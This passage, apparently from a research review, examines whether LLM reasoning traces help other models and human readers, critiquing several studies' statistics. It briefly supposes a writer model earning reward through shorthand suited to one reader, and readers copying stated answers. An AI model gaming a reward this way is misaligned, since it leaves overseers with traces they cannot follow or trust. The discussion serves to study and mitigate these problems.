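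Perplexity is also an odd measure of helpfulness, because the sentence a reader most needs may be one it wouldn't have predicted, such as an unusual substitution. An evaluator that always picks the most likely sentence will tend to pass over such steps in favor of restatements and routine arithmetic. It will also accept a common mistake as readily as a correct statement that is equally common. Cetin and colleagues' reward avoids the first problem by scoring an explanation both on how plausible it is to the student and on whether it makes the solution more likely.

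### Choosing the reader

A reader that can solve the problems unaided gives little information about whether a trace helps. Suppose a good trace raises a strong reader's success rate from 90% to 95% and a weaker reader's from 30% to 70%. Because each attempt ends in success or failure, small differences take many attempts to detect, and the developer needs about 20 times as many with the strong reader to tell the good trace from a useless one. With the strong reader, the writer also earns nearly full reward for useless traces. A reader that always fails is no better, since every trace then earns the same reward. Kirchner and colleagues' results with very large and very small checkers fit this pattern, although their checkers judged solutions instead of finishing them.

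The best reader therefore changes with the problem's difficulty and the writer's skill. A developer could test each reader without showing it a reasoning trace, then use only the problems that reader sometimes gets wrong. Lee and colleagues left out the easiest MATH problems based on the benchmark's difficulty ratings rather than on what the reader could solve.

Relying on a single reader creates another risk, because a trace can earn a high reward by suiting that reader without being clear to others. Suppose a related reader succeeds 90% of the time with a trace full of shared shorthand, and an unrelated reader succeeds 40% of the time. With a plainer trace, both succeed 80% of the time. Training with only the related reader favors the shorthand trace, 90% to 80%, while averaging the two readers' success rates favors the plainer one, 80% to 65%.

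None of these experiments trains a writer with several readers at once, so we don't know whether varied readers would help in practice. The extra computation looks manageable, since one 3B reader added about 7% in Lee and colleagues' set-up and three would add about 22%. The natural test would be to train one writer with a single reader and another with several, then give both writers' traces to a model from a family not used in training. The readers would need to be similarly able, or the weakest might hold back the writer, as the Llama reader seems to have done.

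Using varied readers wouldn't prevent every problem. Pal and colleagues warn that different models can share a bias toward the same explanation, which is likely when they have learned from much the same text. Any reader can also copy a number stated in the reasoning. Transfer utility would have the same weakness if a developer used it as a reward. A program would have to remove stated answers from the prefixes before the readers see them, or penalize the writer for including them, as Cetin and colleagues do.

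## Whether reasoning that helps models also helps people

All the models that read the reasoning in these experiments share a basic design and were trained on much the same text. Human readers differ most from the model that wrote the reasoning. They tire, skim and lose track of a long page, and they may not know a formula that every model has memorized.

A person can like a reasoning trace, understand it, or use it to solve a problem or check an answer. One of these doesn't guarantee the others, since a smooth argument with a wrong step may be pleasant to read but useless for checking. Experiments with model readers measure whether the reader can use a trace, while many studies of people measure only whether they like it or think they understand it.

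### Do people like the traces that models agree on?

Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces for medical calculations. The traces came from GPT-OSS-20B alone, DAPO-Qwen-32B alone, and two of the ensembles described in the previous section. Each person saw five problems, rated the traces from 1 to 5 for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had understood them, and ranked the traces overall.

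Configurations whose traces made models agree more also got higher ratings. The favorite was the ensemble in which QwQ and DAPO proposed sentences and GPT-OSS chose among them. For clarity, it scored 1.58 points higher than GPT-OSS alone, compared with 1.16 points higher for DAPO alone and only 0.31 for the other ensemble, in which GPT-OSS proposed sentences.

Four configurations are too few to establish much, since a correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Both popular configurations contained DAPO's writing and both unpopular ones contained GPT-OSS's, so people may simply have preferred one model's style. The researchers also ran GPT-OSS at its lowest reasoning effort, which probably made its traces terse. The significance tests use 375 pairs of ratings per comparison, although 15 people rating five problems each would give only 75.

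Pal and colleagues also conclude that agreement among models predicts people's preferences better than accuracy does. But model readers had almost the same average accuracy with all four configurations, so accuracy could hardly have predicted those preferences.

The participants didn't use the traces for a task, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations. The study therefore didn't test whether participants who were confident that they understood a trace actually did.

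### Traces that teach models but tire people

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared what helps a model learn with what people find clear. The questions were about which of a person's jobs or positions overlapped in time, given a list of dated facts. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the fact, and short rule-generated traces that name the type of overlap and quote the fact that answers the question.

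R1's traces produced the most accurate student in three of the four cases, and the rule-generated traces did worst of the four kinds. The researchers also recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate five examples each on a 5-point scale. The paper reports the results as medians, but they are probably averages, since they aren't whole numbers and the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be.

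| | R1's trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |

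People liked R1's traces least, even though models learned best from them. The traces were still intelligible, with clarity ratings above the middle of the scale. Summaries of the same reasoning scored about a point higher, which suggests that people objected more to the traces' length and wandering than to any alien idea in them. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) similarly complained that long traces were repetitive and had no summary, and they lost track of the reasoning when a model corrected itself or jumped ahead.

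Such scores are a poor measure of content, as the ratings for gaps show. People saw fewer gaps in the summaries than in the full traces, even though a summary of under 100 words must leave out some of the steps in its source. They were probably rating how easy the text was to read.

The rule-generated traces may have done badly as training data because they leave out intermediate steps. A model with a billion parameters may need traces that compare each pair of dates, as R1's do at length. A person can compare a few dates at a glance and needs only the relevant fact, so would find those steps unnecessary.

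Training on the rule-generated traces could be worse than training on answers alone. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a related paper by the same researchers, Qwen3-1.7B reached 52.9% accuracy when trained on these traces, 60.3% when trained on answers alone, and 63.9% when trained on traces constructed to cite the wrong facts. Across three sets of questions and three student models, correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of seven comparisons, so neither had a consistent advantage.

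A student trained on the wrong facts can mislead a person even when its answer is right. Asked where a man worked while he was also employed at a university in 1965 and 1966, one Llama student cited a job he held in February 1959, then correctly named a museum. Anyone who used that trace to check the answer would have reason to reject it. (This paper reports the same human ratings as the other one, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence about people.)

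### Which steps do people think matter?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested understanding directly. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 grade-school math problems and found out which sentences influenced later ones:

1. They chose a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving the rest of the trace alone.
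2. The model wrote the target sentence again, always taking its most likely next token.
3. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was to the old one, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it hadn't.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target, and showed how the target would have begun without that sentence. The participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48%. Neither a background in science or engineering nor more time spent on a question made a significant difference.

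The participants' mistakes were systematic. On half the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. They scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is about five standard errors below guessing (counting only the variation between participants), so something in those traces led people to choose the wrong sentences.

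One of the paper's examples suggests what that might be. A problem states that a man runs 60 meters in each sprint, and the target sentence repeats this. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence differently. One of the options is an earlier sentence that also gives the distance. It looks like the source, but without it the model can still read the distance in the problem.

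The test partly measures whether people can tell what prompts a model to take up one topic before another, which they don't need to know to follow the arithmetic. This makes it closer to a test of whether people can see how the model worked than of whether the trace helps them. Levy and colleagues also didn't give the questions to other models, which would have shown whether the difficulty is specific to people.

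### Checking answers with a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how people use LLM explanations. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for most of them to solve. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The five groups of 25 each saw something different alongside the problem. The figures are percentages.

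| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | – |
| R1's full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

People found the full traces least helpful, but they judged answers as accurately with them as with any other text. The argument for the answer was the most popular and led people to accept the most wrong answers. People seem to have called a full trace helpful when they found it convincing. They accepted 87% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but their judgments were right more often when they called it unhelpful (67% vs. 56%).

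Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support this for full traces. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The researchers also write that traces increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but it fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with the full trace.

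The groups are too small to rank the formats. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 5 points, and people shown the full trace were 6.6 points more accurate than people shown only the answer. The safest conclusion is that people judged no less accurately with R1's traces, despite their low opinion of them.

Rewriting reasoning for people has the opposite problem, because they like the result but it may not help them. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a Llama model divide its solutions into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depend on which. In a study of 80 people, those who saw this format rated it easier to use than ordinary reasoning (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful. They correctly judged 62% of the answers, compared with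 68% for the other group, a difference of about one standard error. The new format was about three times as long, which may have canceled out any benefit from the structure.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar split among 50 people who compared six formats, all written by GPT-5. The most popular format, the favorite of 26%, states a plan and then carries it out. When the researchers planted an error, people located it 57.1% of the time in this format and 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. People also wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions in the plan format and 7.7% of the correct plain ones, but there were so few judgments per format that this gap may reflect the answers of about three people. The solutions averaged about four steps, so the result may not apply to traces thousands of tokens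 long.

Some errors are hard to notice in any format. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people had the most trouble detecting omitted steps, and that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. A person may therefore not notice a missing step in a terse trace like GPT-OSS's. A model's trace can also stay coherent when its reasoning fails, whereas people who are getting a problem wrong become less coherent and more openly doubtful, according to *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025).

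### Can a panel of models stand in for people?

Testing traces on people is slow and expensive. Pal and colleagues suggest that testing them on several different models instead could work as models get better at simulating users, though the shared biases mentioned in the previous section could make the results unreliable.

Adding more models doesn't remove a shared bias. If the scores of any two models on the panel correlate at 0.6, averaging five of them is equivalent to averaging 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent readers, and adding more models can't raise that above 1.7. Even that figure assumes that the models' average is the right target. If a medical trace uses a formula without stating it, every model on the panel may supply the formula itself and rate the trace as complete, while a person who doesn't know the formula can't follow the first line.

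People also have weaknesses that a panel of models lacks, such as getting frustrated by a long trace, so a panel would probably have missed the main complaint about R1's traces. The ratings from Bhambri and colleagues give clear reason not to rely on models to predict which traces people will like.

The case for a panel is stronger if the aim is to predict which traces people can use. Other models learned well from R1's traces, and people judged answers at least as well with the traces as with summaries. In the prover–verifier games, training against a small model that checked solutions also made the solutions easier for people to judge. But the people in these studies were checking answers, whereas most of the model readers were solving problems or learning to solve them.

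A proper test would have both people and models try to finish problems from trace prefixes that don't state the answer, and also with no trace. It would need many more writers than Pal and colleagues' four configurations. With the 12 writers that Roytburg and colleagues studied, a correlation of about 0.58 between people's gains and the panel's would be statistically significant. Participants would have to know enough to finish the problems, which rules out most people for competition mathematics but not for grade-school problems or logic puzzles.

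Until someone runs such a test, a panel of models is most useful for screening traces. If equally able models from several families can't use a trace that its writer can, there is little reason to expect that people can. Even if all the models can use it, researchers still need to test it with people.
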